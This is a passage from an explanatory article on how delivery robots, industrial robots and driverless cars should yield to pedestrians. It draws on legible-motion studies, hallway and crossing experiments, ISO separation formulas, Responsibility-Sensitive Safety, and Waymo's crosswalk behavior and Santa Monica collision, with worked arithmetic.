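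These robots come close to the approach that Trautman rejected, because they rely on people to clear the way. Forecasts that people will move may well be accurate in Seoul, but partly because the robots prompt them to. Data from such streets could make a robot too confident when it meets someone who doesn't hear the horn or can't move quickly.

People who work on the street had adapted to the robots' routines. A cargo driver moved his cart aside at lunchtime, when two robots usually came past. When a parked bicycle blocked the way, a robot waited until someone moved the bicycle. The fieldwork shows who adjusted, but Cheon and Shin didn't count how often people yielded or measure how much time they lost.

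Small delays add up across a fleet. If 100 robots each have 200 encounters a day and delay a pedestrian by one second each time, people lose about 2,000 hours a year, worth roughly $44,000 at the official value of time. The company bears none of that loss, so going first will look cheaper in its accounts than it is. If the robots yield instead and lose three seconds each time, the fleet loses about 6,000 working hours a year, which gives the company a reason to find faster ways to yield.

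The lost time is also unevenly shared. In Tan and colleagues' simulation, the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians waited about four times as long as the average. On a real sidewalk, most people can step aside in a moment, but someone on crutches or pushing a stroller may have to stop completely or may have no room to move over.

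## Yielding in a way people can read

A robot can yield and still delay a person. If the woman at the crossing sees the robot slow down but can't tell whether it is letting her pass, she may slow down too, and both lose time. A yield works well only if she can recognize it early enough to keep walking.

### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that are easy to confuse. Motion is legible if someone watching can quickly and confidently infer what the robot intends. It is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the intention would expect. As formulas:

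legible motion = the motion with the highest P(intent | motion)

predictable motion = the motion with the highest P(motion | intent)

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. The predictable movement goes straight to the target, but at first an observer can't tell which object the hand is heading for. The legible movement bends away from the other object, which takes longer but makes the target clear.

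The same thing can happen in a corridor. Suppose a robot is driving down the middle toward a woman and intends to pass on its left. After 4 metres it has to be half a metre left of the centre line. She thinks it equally likely that the robot will end up half a metre to the right. In a simple version of the usual model, the probability she gives each side is proportional to e^(−L/λ). L is the distance the robot has covered plus the straight line from there to that side's passing point, and λ is larger the less attention she pays. With a λ of 5 centimetres, the robot's first metre has these effects:

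| First metre | Probability she gives to the left | Extra distance for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Straight down the middle | 50% | 1 cm |
| Straight toward the passing point, a turn of 7° | 69% | None |
| A turn of 30° to the left | 96% | 10 cm |

The 7-degree turn is the shortest way to pass on the left, so it is the most predictable. Under the same model, someone who knew the robot's intention would consider the 30-degree turn only about an eighth as likely, but that turn is much more legible.

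A turn of 60 degrees would raise the probability to 99%, but a real person might conclude that the robot was heading for a door in the side wall. The model can't represent this possibility because it includes only two intentions. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerating a movement helped up to a point, after which people became less sure what the robot was doing. They therefore limit how far a legible movement may depart from the expected one.

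The answer also depends on what counts as the robot's intent. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) point out in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that much earlier work on robots among pedestrians took intent to mean the robot's destination. Under that definition, the shortest path to the far end of a corridor is both the most predictable and the most legible, since a robot heading for the other end would never take it. So a robot that makes its destination clear drives straight down the middle, which gives the woman no clue about which side to take.

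### Adding legibility to the planner

A planner can treat legibility as one more item in the cost of a path:

cost = a_F × J_F + a_L × J_L

J_F covers safety, progress and obstacles, and the two a's set how much each part counts. J_L is the sum of −w × P(intent | motion) over the path's steps, so J_L is lower for a path that makes the intent clear.

The weight w is largest at the start. Any path that passes on the left eventually makes the side obvious, but by then the woman has already had to choose. The planner that Goyal and colleagues used covers ten steps of 0.3 seconds, and the weight falls steadily from 0.67 at the first step to 0.07 at the last. The first three steps, less than a second in all, account for almost half of the total weight.

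### Signalling a side in a hallway

Goyal and colleagues compared five planners in a mock hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Forty-five people walked back and forth to put colored stickers on easels at the two ends. A robot drove the opposite way at 0.33 metres per second, so they met it head-on each time. Afterwards, they rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales.

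| What the robot's motion signalled | Time left when the conflict ended (s) | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The side on which the two already seemed to be passing (Social Momentum) | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take, updated constantly | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| A side chosen at random beforehand | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
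| Nothing | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Its destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

The conflict ended when the robot and the person were on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart and stayed that way. When the robot signalled a side, the conflict ended about a second earlier relative to their closest approach, and people changed speed less abruptly than with the last two planners. People rated the robot as more competent only if it also updated the side as they moved. Some participants complained that the robot with a fixed side seemed aimless or didn't adapt to how they walked.

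A robot that moves aside widens the expected gap even if the person has understood nothing, so the time left doesn't measure understanding alone. But people did more than three-quarters of the avoiding with every planner, which suggests that their own earlier movements explain much of the difference. Local custom doesn't explain the difference, because the robot that chose its side at random still did much better than the two that signalled no side. People and robot passed on the same side in only about half of the encounters with that robot, compared with 69% overall.

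Participants didn't find it significantly easier to tell where one robot was going than another, perhaps because they all knew that each robot was going to the other end.

In the second study, another 45 people listened to a recorded passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone while they walked. The conflict ended 2.35 seconds before the closest point with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the other updated signal and 0.81 seconds with no signal. People's average acceleration was lower with Social Momentum than with no signal, by 0.19 metres per second squared at a typical walking pace and 0.25 at a faster pace. Yet their ratings of the three robots didn't differ significantly, so a company that relied on questionnaires would have missed the signals' effect on distracted people.

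Goyal and colleagues expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of this. The times were longer than in the first study for every planner. This may be partly because distracted people walked more slowly, so the longer times don't mean distraction made the signals clearer.

### Who goes first at a crossing

A robot and a person have to agree on which side to pass in a corridor and who goes first at a crossing. Two people at a crossing usually settle the order just by walking. The one slightly ahead speeds up a little, the other slows down and passes behind, and they rarely change the order once it is set.

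In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) tested whether people do the same with a robot that never adjusts. Seven people walked across a gymnasium while a robot 1.42 metres tall crossed their path at a constant 1.4 metres per second. In 174 of the 243 trials, the person was on course to go first when the encounter began, but in 70 of those (40%) they gave way. Nobody who was on course to go second went first. The team suggests that people saw passing in front of the robot as dangerous because it looked heavy and they didn't know how it was controlled.

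*How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot* (2018) tested a robot programmed to follow the rule people follow. Two metres before the crossing point, the robot turned to pass behind a person who was ahead of it, or in front of one who was behind. Ten people took part in 279 trials. In the 166 trials where the person was on course to go first, the person gave way in 22 (13%).

A constant-velocity forecast correctly predicted who would go first in 71% of trials with the robot that never adjusted, and in 91% with the robot that followed the human rule. When people can read a robot's yielding, they have less reason to hesitate, and their next move is easier to predict.

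Part of that improvement follows directly from the second robot's motion, which preserved the expected order. The instructions also differed. The team told people in the first study that an obstacle might interfere with them, and people in the second that the robot might adapt to them. People who meet a robot on a sidewalk get no such instructions.

### Stopping, slowing and backing off

The most obvious way for a robot to yield is to stop, but people can't always tell why it has stopped. In *Back-off*, Reinhardt, Prasch and Bengler consider standing still a poor way to show that a robot is giving way. They designed a short backward movement for narrow passages and showed 167 people videos of it and three other movements. It was the most legible of the four. In *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, Reinhardt and Bengler (2021) suggest that how a robot should back up depends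 on its size and the observer's viewpoint. Participants in the *Back-off* study only watched videos, so it doesn't show whether backing up would get people to walk through sooner. On a busy sidewalk, the robot would also have to check that nobody was close behind it.

In trials reported in July 2026, some people misread a robot's caution. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot Using a Predictive Social Force Model*, had ten young men each walk toward a robot twenty times in a hall about 3.2 metres wide. Two of the four planners reacted to the time left before a collision. They slowed the robot earlier than the others and almost stopped it just before it reached the person. By the researchers' measurements this was safer, but some participants took the near-stop for hesitation and reported more discomfort. Even so, one of these two planners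 had the highest median comfort rating, 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for each of the other three.

*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) compared that planner with a remote-controlled robot moving at a steady 1.4 metres per second. People were more comfortable with the remote-controlled robot, although it kept about the same distance from them and left less time before a possible collision. They also rated its movement as smoother, which the researchers think is the likely reason they were more comfortable.

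So a robot should probably start slowing early. Suppose the robot at the crossing decides to stop half a metre short of the conflict zone. If it brakes as late and as hard as it can, it drives at full speed for another 1.5 seconds, and the woman walks 2 metres without any sign that it will yield. If it starts slowing at once, at 0.45 metres per second squared, it loses 30% of its speed in the first second and stops in the same place after 3.3 seconds, before she reaches the zone. The robot loses no time by braking gently, because it has to wait for her either way.

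Surveys suggest that people like robots to slow or stop for them at a crossing. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, showed 116 people sketches of a self-driving golf cart in places such as airports and shopping malls. When the cart met a pedestrian at a right angle, respondents felt safer if it stopped or slowed than if it steered around the person at the same speed, and the advantage over steering was about twice as large for stopping as for slowing. They also felt safer if the cart stopped for a child than if it steered around the child. If the cart went first, they felt safer when it used lights and sound than when it gave no warning.

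This doesn't contradict the hallway trials. A sketch can't show whether a robot stops early or late. Also, a robot that stops short of a crossing leaves the person's path clear, but in a head-on encounter a stopped robot is still in the way, so moving to one side may be better.

### How a standoff begins and ends

In a standoff, a robot and a person each wait for the other to go, or both keep stepping to the same side. Siebinga and Abbink (2025), in *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model to prevent the sidewalk salsa?*, trained a simulated robot to avoid repeatedly stepping to the same side as a pedestrian. The simulated pedestrian estimates the risk of a collision from the robot's position and heading, and changes course if the risk gets too high.

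A robot using the social force model stayed in the middle until it was close, and the pedestrian's estimate of the risk almost always reached that limit. A robot trained to pick a side early did better. The best robot, which was also trained to keep her risk estimate low, stayed in the middle until its heading would influence her, then turned clearly to one side, and she hardly had to adjust. All 600 simulated encounters ended without a collision, but nobody has yet checked this pedestrian model against real people.

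Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, designed a rule that makes a robot commit to a side even if it has no reason to prefer one. The robot stores a number z, which is positive for left and negative for right, and updates it continuously:

rate of change of z = −d × z + u × tanh(α × z + γ × h + b)

Here h depends on which way the person is heading, b is any built-in bias, and d, α and γ are fixed settings. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1. The value of u, which the team calls attention, rises as the person approaches.

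If a woman walks straight at an unbiased robot, h and b are both zero. While z is small, it then changes at a rate of about (u × α − d) × z. If u is below d/α, any slight preference fades and the robot keeps going straight. Once u rises above d/α, even a tiny preference caused by sensor noise grows until the robot turns to one side. The woman can then respond to the turn, but if she doesn't, the robot still goes around her.

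The team tried this with people who passed on the left, passed on the right or acted as if unaware of the robot. They ran 90 trials, half with a maximum turn of 45 degrees and half with 30. The robot passes people more reliably with the wider limit and more efficiently with the narrower one. Cathcart and colleagues guarantee that the robot will choose a side, but not that there is room on that side. Their robot also moves at a constant speed, so a robot on a sidewalk would need a separate check that it can still stop.

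At a crossing, the robot commits by choosing who goes first and sticking to that choice, but frequent replanning can prevent it from doing so. Suppose the robot has stopped half a metre short of the zone. The woman is 2 metres from the zone and has slowed to 0.7 metres per second while she works out what the robot is doing. A constant-velocity forecast predicts that she will arrive in 2.9 seconds. The robot can start up and clear the zone in 2.6 seconds if it gains 1 metre per second every second up to its usual speed. By that forecast, it would be clear before she arrives, so it goes.

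But she has just seen it stop, so she speeds up to 1.4 metres per second and reaches the zone after 1.4 seconds, when the front of the robot is half a metre inside it. If the robot had never slowed, she would have kept her original pace and arrived half a second after it had left, so signalling a yield and then withdrawing it can be worse than not yielding at all.

The forecast failed because it treated her hesitation as her plan rather than as a response to the robot. Once a robot has visibly yielded, it shouldn't cancel the yield just because a new forecast shows a gap. It should wait until she has passed or has clearly stopped to let it go. If both have stopped, the robot could back up slightly to show again that it is yielding. None of these experiments tested a withdrawn yield, so this advice is based on the arithmetic and on how people responded to clearer signals.

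### People who don't see the signal

In the corridor example, the 30-degree turn gave the woman 96% confidence because she was paying close attention (λ = 5 centimetres). If λ is 50 centimetres, the same turn gives her only 58% confidence. As λ grows further, her confidence approaches 50% however the robot moves.

A blind pedestrian can't see the robot turn, and neither can someone it approaches from behind. Golchoubian and colleagues found that people worried more about a cart coming from behind than from the front or side, and that not hearing it was one of their main concerns. Sound would reach some of these people, but not someone who is deaf or wearing headphones. Sound can also become a demand that people move, as it did with the delivery robots in Seoul.

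The distracted people in the hallway study were easier to communicate with than many pedestrians are. They knew the robot was there, they met it at a third of a metre per second, and a gong sounded when it was ready to move. The results may not apply to someone who is reading a message and doesn't know a robot is on the sidewalk.

As with a gap in a crowd, a robot shouldn't rely on a person's response to its signal until it sees that response. If she doesn't respond, the robot has to leave enough room for her to continue as if it weren't there. If she is blind, it also has to stop outside her path, because she could walk into a silent robot even though it has yielded.

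## Rules that require yielding whatever the forecast says

If a robot decides every encounter by comparing risk with delay, it can always go first when its forecast is confident enough. Some laws and safety standards rule this out by basing the duty to yield on where a person is or how far she could get, regardless of what she will probably do.

### Waymo at a marked crosswalk

In December 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post technology columnist, described stepping onto a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco and waiting for Waymo's robotaxis to stop. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that more than a dozen drove past him in a week. Fowler tried more than 20 times, and a car stopped about three times in ten, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* If cars stopped 6 times out of 20,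 the true rate at that crosswalk could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

Waymo told Fowler that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, as well as the speed and distance of other vehicles. The company added that a car might not stop if the cars next to it don't. Fowler called it hubris to assume that Waymo's predictions override a law designed to protect him.

Under *Vehicle Code section 21950*, as published by Public.Law, a driver "shall yield the right-of-way to a pedestrian crossing the roadway" in a marked crosswalk. A driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must also slow down or do whatever else is necessary to keep them safe. Pedestrians may not suddenly step in front of a vehicle that is dangerously close or delay traffic unnecessarily, but drivers still owe them due care if they do.

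Waymo's case depends partly on what "crossing" means. A person waiting for a friend beside a crosswalk isn't crossing, and a car that stopped for everyone near a curb would often hold up traffic needlessly. Stopping can also be risky on a road with several lanes, because a pedestrian may walk past the stopped car into the path of another car she can't see. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* notes that the road had a 35 mph limit and that many human drivers didn't stop either. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in The Robot Report, says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do.

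But Fowler was already standing in the crosswalk, and the duty to protect a pedestrian there doesn't depend on whether the pedestrian is moving. Philip Koopman, who researches driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that Waymo's cars should stop conspicuously, which might encourage other drivers to do the same. The low crash rate doesn't settle the dispute, because pedestrians who hang back prevent crashes by giving up their right of way.

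Forward motion is also a poor signal of intent to cross at a crosswalk, since a careful pedestrian doesn't walk until the car slows down. If the car treats her waiting as evidence that she won't cross, it keeps going, and so she keeps waiting. The forecast comes true because the car acted on it, so a company that checked the forecasts' calibration on such encounters would find nothing wrong. Fowler said he could make a car stop by darting into the street, so a car that follows this policy yields to reckless pedestrians but not to careful ones.

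A rule that the car must stop for anyone in the crosswalk avoids this problem, but it works only if the car can stop in time. From 35 mph, a car needs about 41 metres to stop gently (at 3 m/s²) and 17 metres to stop hard (at 7 m/s²). If someone steps out 25 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only by braking hard, which may endanger people behind it. From 20 mph, the distances are 13 and 6 metres. A workable rule therefore has to limit the car's speed as it approaches a crosswalk where someone is waiting.

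### What has changed since 2024

When Fowler wrote his column, California police had no effective way to ticket a car without a driver. Since July 1, 2026, they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the car was putting people at risk. If the manufacturer doesn't, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

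In November 2026 the department ordered Waymo off California's freeways after problems in construction zones (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways*, 2026). Marc Schreiber, who encountered one of Waymo's more assertive cars in a crosswalk, told the Wall Street Journal that he preferred the cars when they followed traffic laws strictly.

The new notices make a fixed rule more useful, because an officer can see whether a car stopped for someone in a crosswalk but not the probability the car assigned to that person crossing.

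### A distance that allows for the worst case

Industrial robots have a rule that doesn't require any forecast of where a person will go. It is called speed and separation monitoring, and it keeps a moving robot far enough from people that it can stop before anyone reaches it. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people:

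protective distance = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The terms are as follows:

- v_h is the person's speed toward the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed toward her
- T_r is the time the robot takes to react, and T_s is the time it then takes to stop
- S_s is the distance it covers while braking
- C is how far part of a person's body can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it
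- Z_d and Z_r are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot

If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, v_h is 1.6 metres per second. So the formula allows for someone walking straight at the robot, even if she has stood at her workbench all morning.

An arm that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops 0.4 seconds later needs a protective distance of 1.3 metres. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second can cover 0.8 metres in those 0.5 seconds. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it reacts and 0.2 metres while it brakes. The remaining 0.2 metres allows for intrusion and measurement error.

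Published figures for the required distance vary widely. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates 1.17 metres for a real arm, including 0.85 for the person's movement. *Proximity Perception* describes a fast sensing system that needs only 0.236 metres, before allowing for intrusion or errors in locating the person. That arm moves at up to 5 metres per second and stops in a tenth of a second, supposedly within 5 centimetres. With steady braking from top speed it would travel 25 centimetres, raising the total to about 0.44 metres. An outsider can find such a discrepancy with a few lines of arithmetic, which is an advantage of this kind of rule over a neural network's forecast.

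*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that the formula is now in a normative annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot systems. A company must follow a normative annex to comply with the standard.

The robot can slow down as a person gets closer. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to give the highest speed allowed at each distance. By that calculation, the arm in the example may move at 1 metre per second when the person is 1.3 metres away and at about 0.5 metres per second when she is 0.8 metres away. It must be still once she is within 36 centimetres.

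*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement with a laser scanner. The robot stops when someone enters an inner field and runs at full speed when the outer field is clear. When someone is in the outer field but not the inner one, the robot's speed increases linearly with the person's distance.

### Using forecasts without shortening the distance

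The rule wastes a lot of working time when people stay close to the robot but almost never walk into it. An arm may slow each time someone stands 1.2 metres away, whether or not that person moves, so researchers have looked for ways to recover some of the lost time with forecasts.

The safest way to use a forecast is to keep the separation rule unchanged and plan the robot's path with the rule in mind. In *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), the planner forecasts how a person will move, calculates where the rule would slow the robot down, and looks for a faster path. A separate safety controller still limits the robot's speed according to the person's actual distance. If the forecast is wrong, the robot slows or stops and loses a little time, but the protective distance does not change.

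Measuring the person's speed shortens the protective distance more, but the calculation must then allow for her speeding up. If she is standing still, v_h is zero, and the distance in the example falls from 1.3 metres to 0.5. But if she starts walking just as the robot relies on that measurement, and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, she covers 25 centimetres before the arm stops. The arm covers 30, so they collide, because the total of 55 centimetres is more than the 0.5 metres between them. Adding her 25 centimetres makes the protective distance 0.75 metres, which is enough for this case and still little more than half the original.

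Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use acceleration in a similar way. They object that standard controllers assume a person will move at constant speed, and so estimate the smallest separation inaccurately and stop the robot needlessly. Their controller uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close she would get if the robot made a worst-case stop, and it limits the robot's movement accordingly. The better of their two versions had 63% less average path error than the other because it made fewer large detours to avoid her.

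Measuring acceleration helps most when a person is already slowing down. Someone who approaches at 1.6 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second covers only 55 centimetres in half a second, rather than the 80 she would cover at a constant speed. But she could speed up again, so to keep the guarantee, engineers need to use the largest acceleration she could plausibly manage, not just the measured one.

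A company can also use records of where people usually stand to plan its safety zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* tracks people around a robot, builds a heatmap of their positions and proposes new zones, which it compares with the old ones by cost, working time and floor space. This could reveal that a layout needlessly sends workers through a protective zone every few minutes. But a company would be wrong to make a zone smaller than the formula requires just because people rarely enter it, since the heatmap may miss rare events, such as someone going round the back to pick up a dropped tool.

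### The same formula on a sidewalk

If the delivery robot at the crossing takes 0.1 seconds to react, it stops after about 0.4 seconds. With the same 20-centimetre allowance for intrusion and measurement error, its protective distance is about 1.2 metres.

A mobile robot shouldn't always stop when someone comes within that distance. The woman comes within 1.2 metres of the conflict zone after about 3.1 seconds, while the back of the robot is still in the zone. If the robot braked then, it would stop with its last 20 centimetres in her way. An arm that stops near a worker is usually safe, but a sidewalk robot may need to keep moving to get out of someone's path.

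The rule therefore has to apply before the robot enters the zone. The robot should go only if it can leave the zone before the woman could arrive at her assumed top speed. At 1.8 seconds, the last moment when it can stop short, the robot needs another 1.7 seconds to clear the zone, and she is about 3.1 metres away. If her top speed is assumed to be 1.6 metres per second, she could cover 2.7 metres in that time, so the robot may go, although only 16 centimetres remain after the 20-centimetre allowance. If it is assumed to be 2 metres per second, she could cover 3.4 metres, and the robot must yield.

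The figure of 1.6 metres per second is for someone walking, and many people run on sidewalks. Somebody still has to forecast how fast people in general might move, even though the robot doesn't need to forecast what this woman will do.

### Which standards cover robots among the public

A sidewalk robot's maker can't rely on the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-1:2025, to decide when the robot must yield. Its scope excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can access (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025).

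The current standard for service robots is ISO 13482, from 2014. Its replacement is a final draft in the approval phase, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024). The draft covers physical contact between people and robots used for personal or commercial services, but it contains no requirements for service robots taking part in road traffic. A delivery robot that crosses streets would therefore need other rules for the crossings, where a mistake could do the most harm.

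Standards for mobile industrial robots are also unfinished. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* lists ISO 26058-1 as a working draft that covers only workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft for industrial robots that balance actively, including legged ones.

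Humanoids are harder to fit to a separation formula, because a two-legged robot may fall over if it cuts its power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies a related rule for light curtains, which are rows of beams that detect someone crossing a boundary:

distance = K × T + C

K is again 1.6 metres per second for a walking person (or 2 for a reaching arm), T is the total time to stop, and C allows for how far someone gets before breaking enough beams. If a humanoid takes a second to stop and C is 13 centimetres, the curtain has to be 1.73 metres from the robot. If the robot can also walk toward the curtain at half a metre per second, the required distance increases by up to 50 centimetres.

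But nobody has certified that one-second stopping time. A humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride, so the researchers had to use the longest time they measured. They present their result as a worst-case bound and say it isn't a certified distance. A formula is only as reliable as its inputs, and engineers may find it easier to bound a person's top speed than their own robot's stopping time.

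The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which sets legal safety requirements for machines, including autonomous ones, will replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes an amendment that moves machinery to a sectoral approach so that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act don't overlap. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* dates that change to July 27, 2026. The amendment settles which law governs a machine's AI, but designers of a sidewalk robot still have to choose the distance at which it yields.

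### Worst-case rules for cars

Driverless cars can't allow for everything other road users are physically able to do. An oncoming car could swerve across the center line at any moment, and a driverless car that guarded against this couldn't use a two-lane road. Vehicle rules therefore cover only reasonably foreseeable behavior.

The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For one car following another, it sets this minimum distance:

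distance = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − v_f² / (2 × B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B. If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the rear car must stay about 26 metres back. It must do so even if it forecasts a 99.99% chance that the front car will keep its speed.

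RSS also requires a car to be careful where it can't see well, and to avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another, even when it has the right of way. A car that followed these rules would not proceed just because a pedestrian ought to wait.

The guarantee is more about avoiding blame than preventing harm. There would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules and stayed within the assumed limits. But if a cyclist brakes harder or a child runs faster than the assumed maximum, the car may hit them while still complying with the rules.

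IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists what such models must at least consider about other road users in common driving situations, such as how fast they might move, how hard they might brake and whether something might be hiding them. It leaves the numerical values to others, so two companies can follow it and still make different decisions if, for example, one assumes that children run at 3 metres per second and the other assumes 4. The benefit is that a regulator can ask each company for its values and dispute them before anyone is hurt.

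### The child in Santa Monica

The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 couldn't have forecast her path, because she was hidden until just before the collision. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and the school. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign, facing the opposite direction from the Waymo. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth car, hurried between it and the large SUV in front of it, and ran into the Waymo's lane. NHTSA had first said that she came from behind a double-parked SUV.

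The Waymo was empty and had just dropped off a passenger at the school. It was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl did not need an ambulance.

The car had braked to under 6 mph when it hit her. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo cites its own model's estimate that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so braking quickly had a real benefit.

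But "the same situation" includes the speed of 17 mph. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines instead whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children about. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman argues that a careful driver would have avoided the emergency stop by adjusting to the chaos outside the school or taking another route. In Waymo's defense, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many humans, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder.

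Simple arithmetic supports both of them. Braking at a given rate over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. Going from 17 mph to 6 takes off 17² − 6² = 253. The same braking over the same distance would have had these results from other starting speeds:

| Speed before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
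| 15 mph | No impact |

So if the 15 mph limit had continued for another 40 feet and the car had obeyed it, the car would probably have stopped just before reaching her. The calculation relies on Waymo's rounded figures. It also ignores the distance a car covers before its brakes act, which makes the higher speeds look better than they are. The girl came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her even without stopping.

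The same method works for Waymo's imaginary human driver. Slowing from 17 mph to 14 reduces the square of the speed by 93, so a human driving at about 11 mph would have hit her at 6 mph, as the Waymo did. A driver who reacted more slowly than the Waymo but drove more cautiously could therefore have done just as well.

Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) makes this distinction between staying out of a conflict and responding once in one, and it tests only the response. It compares Waymo's cars with NIEON, a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a model, developed with Delft University of Technology, that can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict. Starting that model when the car turned into the street, rather than when the girl appeared,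 would test more fairly whether 17 mph was too fast.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, updated in April 2026, still listed the investigation as ongoing, and neither agency appears to have published a finding since.

### How slowly to pass a hidden person

A rule for hidden pedestrians has to limit the car's speed before anyone appears. Let t be the time between a child's coming into view and her reaching the car's path, t_r the time before the car starts braking, and a its deceleration. The car covers v × t before she reaches its path if it doesn't brake. If its stopping distance is no longer than that, it can either stop short of her or has already passed the point where she enters its path, though she could still run into its side. This gives

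v ≤ 2a × (t − t_r)

Suppose the child runs at 3 metres per second and comes into view 1.5 metres from the car's path, so t is half a second. If t_r is 0.2 seconds and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the limit is 4.2 metres per second, or about 9 mph. If she runs at 4 metres per second, the limit falls to about 5 mph. A rule that allowed for a sprinting child only half a metre from the path would not let the car move at all.

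At 9 mph, the car takes about 11 seconds longer to pass 100 metres of stopped cars than at 17 mph. That costs a passenger about 6 cents at the official value of time. Under the threshold D/H, a delay that small is worth accepting to avoid even a one-in-660,000 chance of a minor injury. Slowing that much looks like an easy choice outside a school at drop-off time, but doing it on every city street with parked cars would make driverless taxis very slow and hold up everyone behind them.

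So the rule needs to specify where it applies, and fixed boundaries can be badly placed. In Santa Monica, the 15 mph zone ended before the line of cars did. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² goes from 15 mph to 17 mph in about 3 metres, so the Waymo could have obeyed the limits inside and outside the zone and still hit the girl.

Right-of-way law wouldn't have protected her either, because she was crossing in the middle of a block. *Pedestrians' Rights And Duties Under California Vehicle Code* (Dolan, 2016) reproduces the section that requires pedestrians outside crosswalks to yield to vehicles near enough to be an immediate hazard. Drivers must still exercise due care, but that duty has no numerical standard, so someone has to judge what it requires at a given place and time, such as outside a school in the morning.

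The company could apply the lower speed when the car detects conditions such as a queue of stopped cars near a school, as well as where there is a sign. This would cover more of the dangerous places, but only if the software recognizes those conditions. A car may break the rule even when the trigger is conspicuous. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

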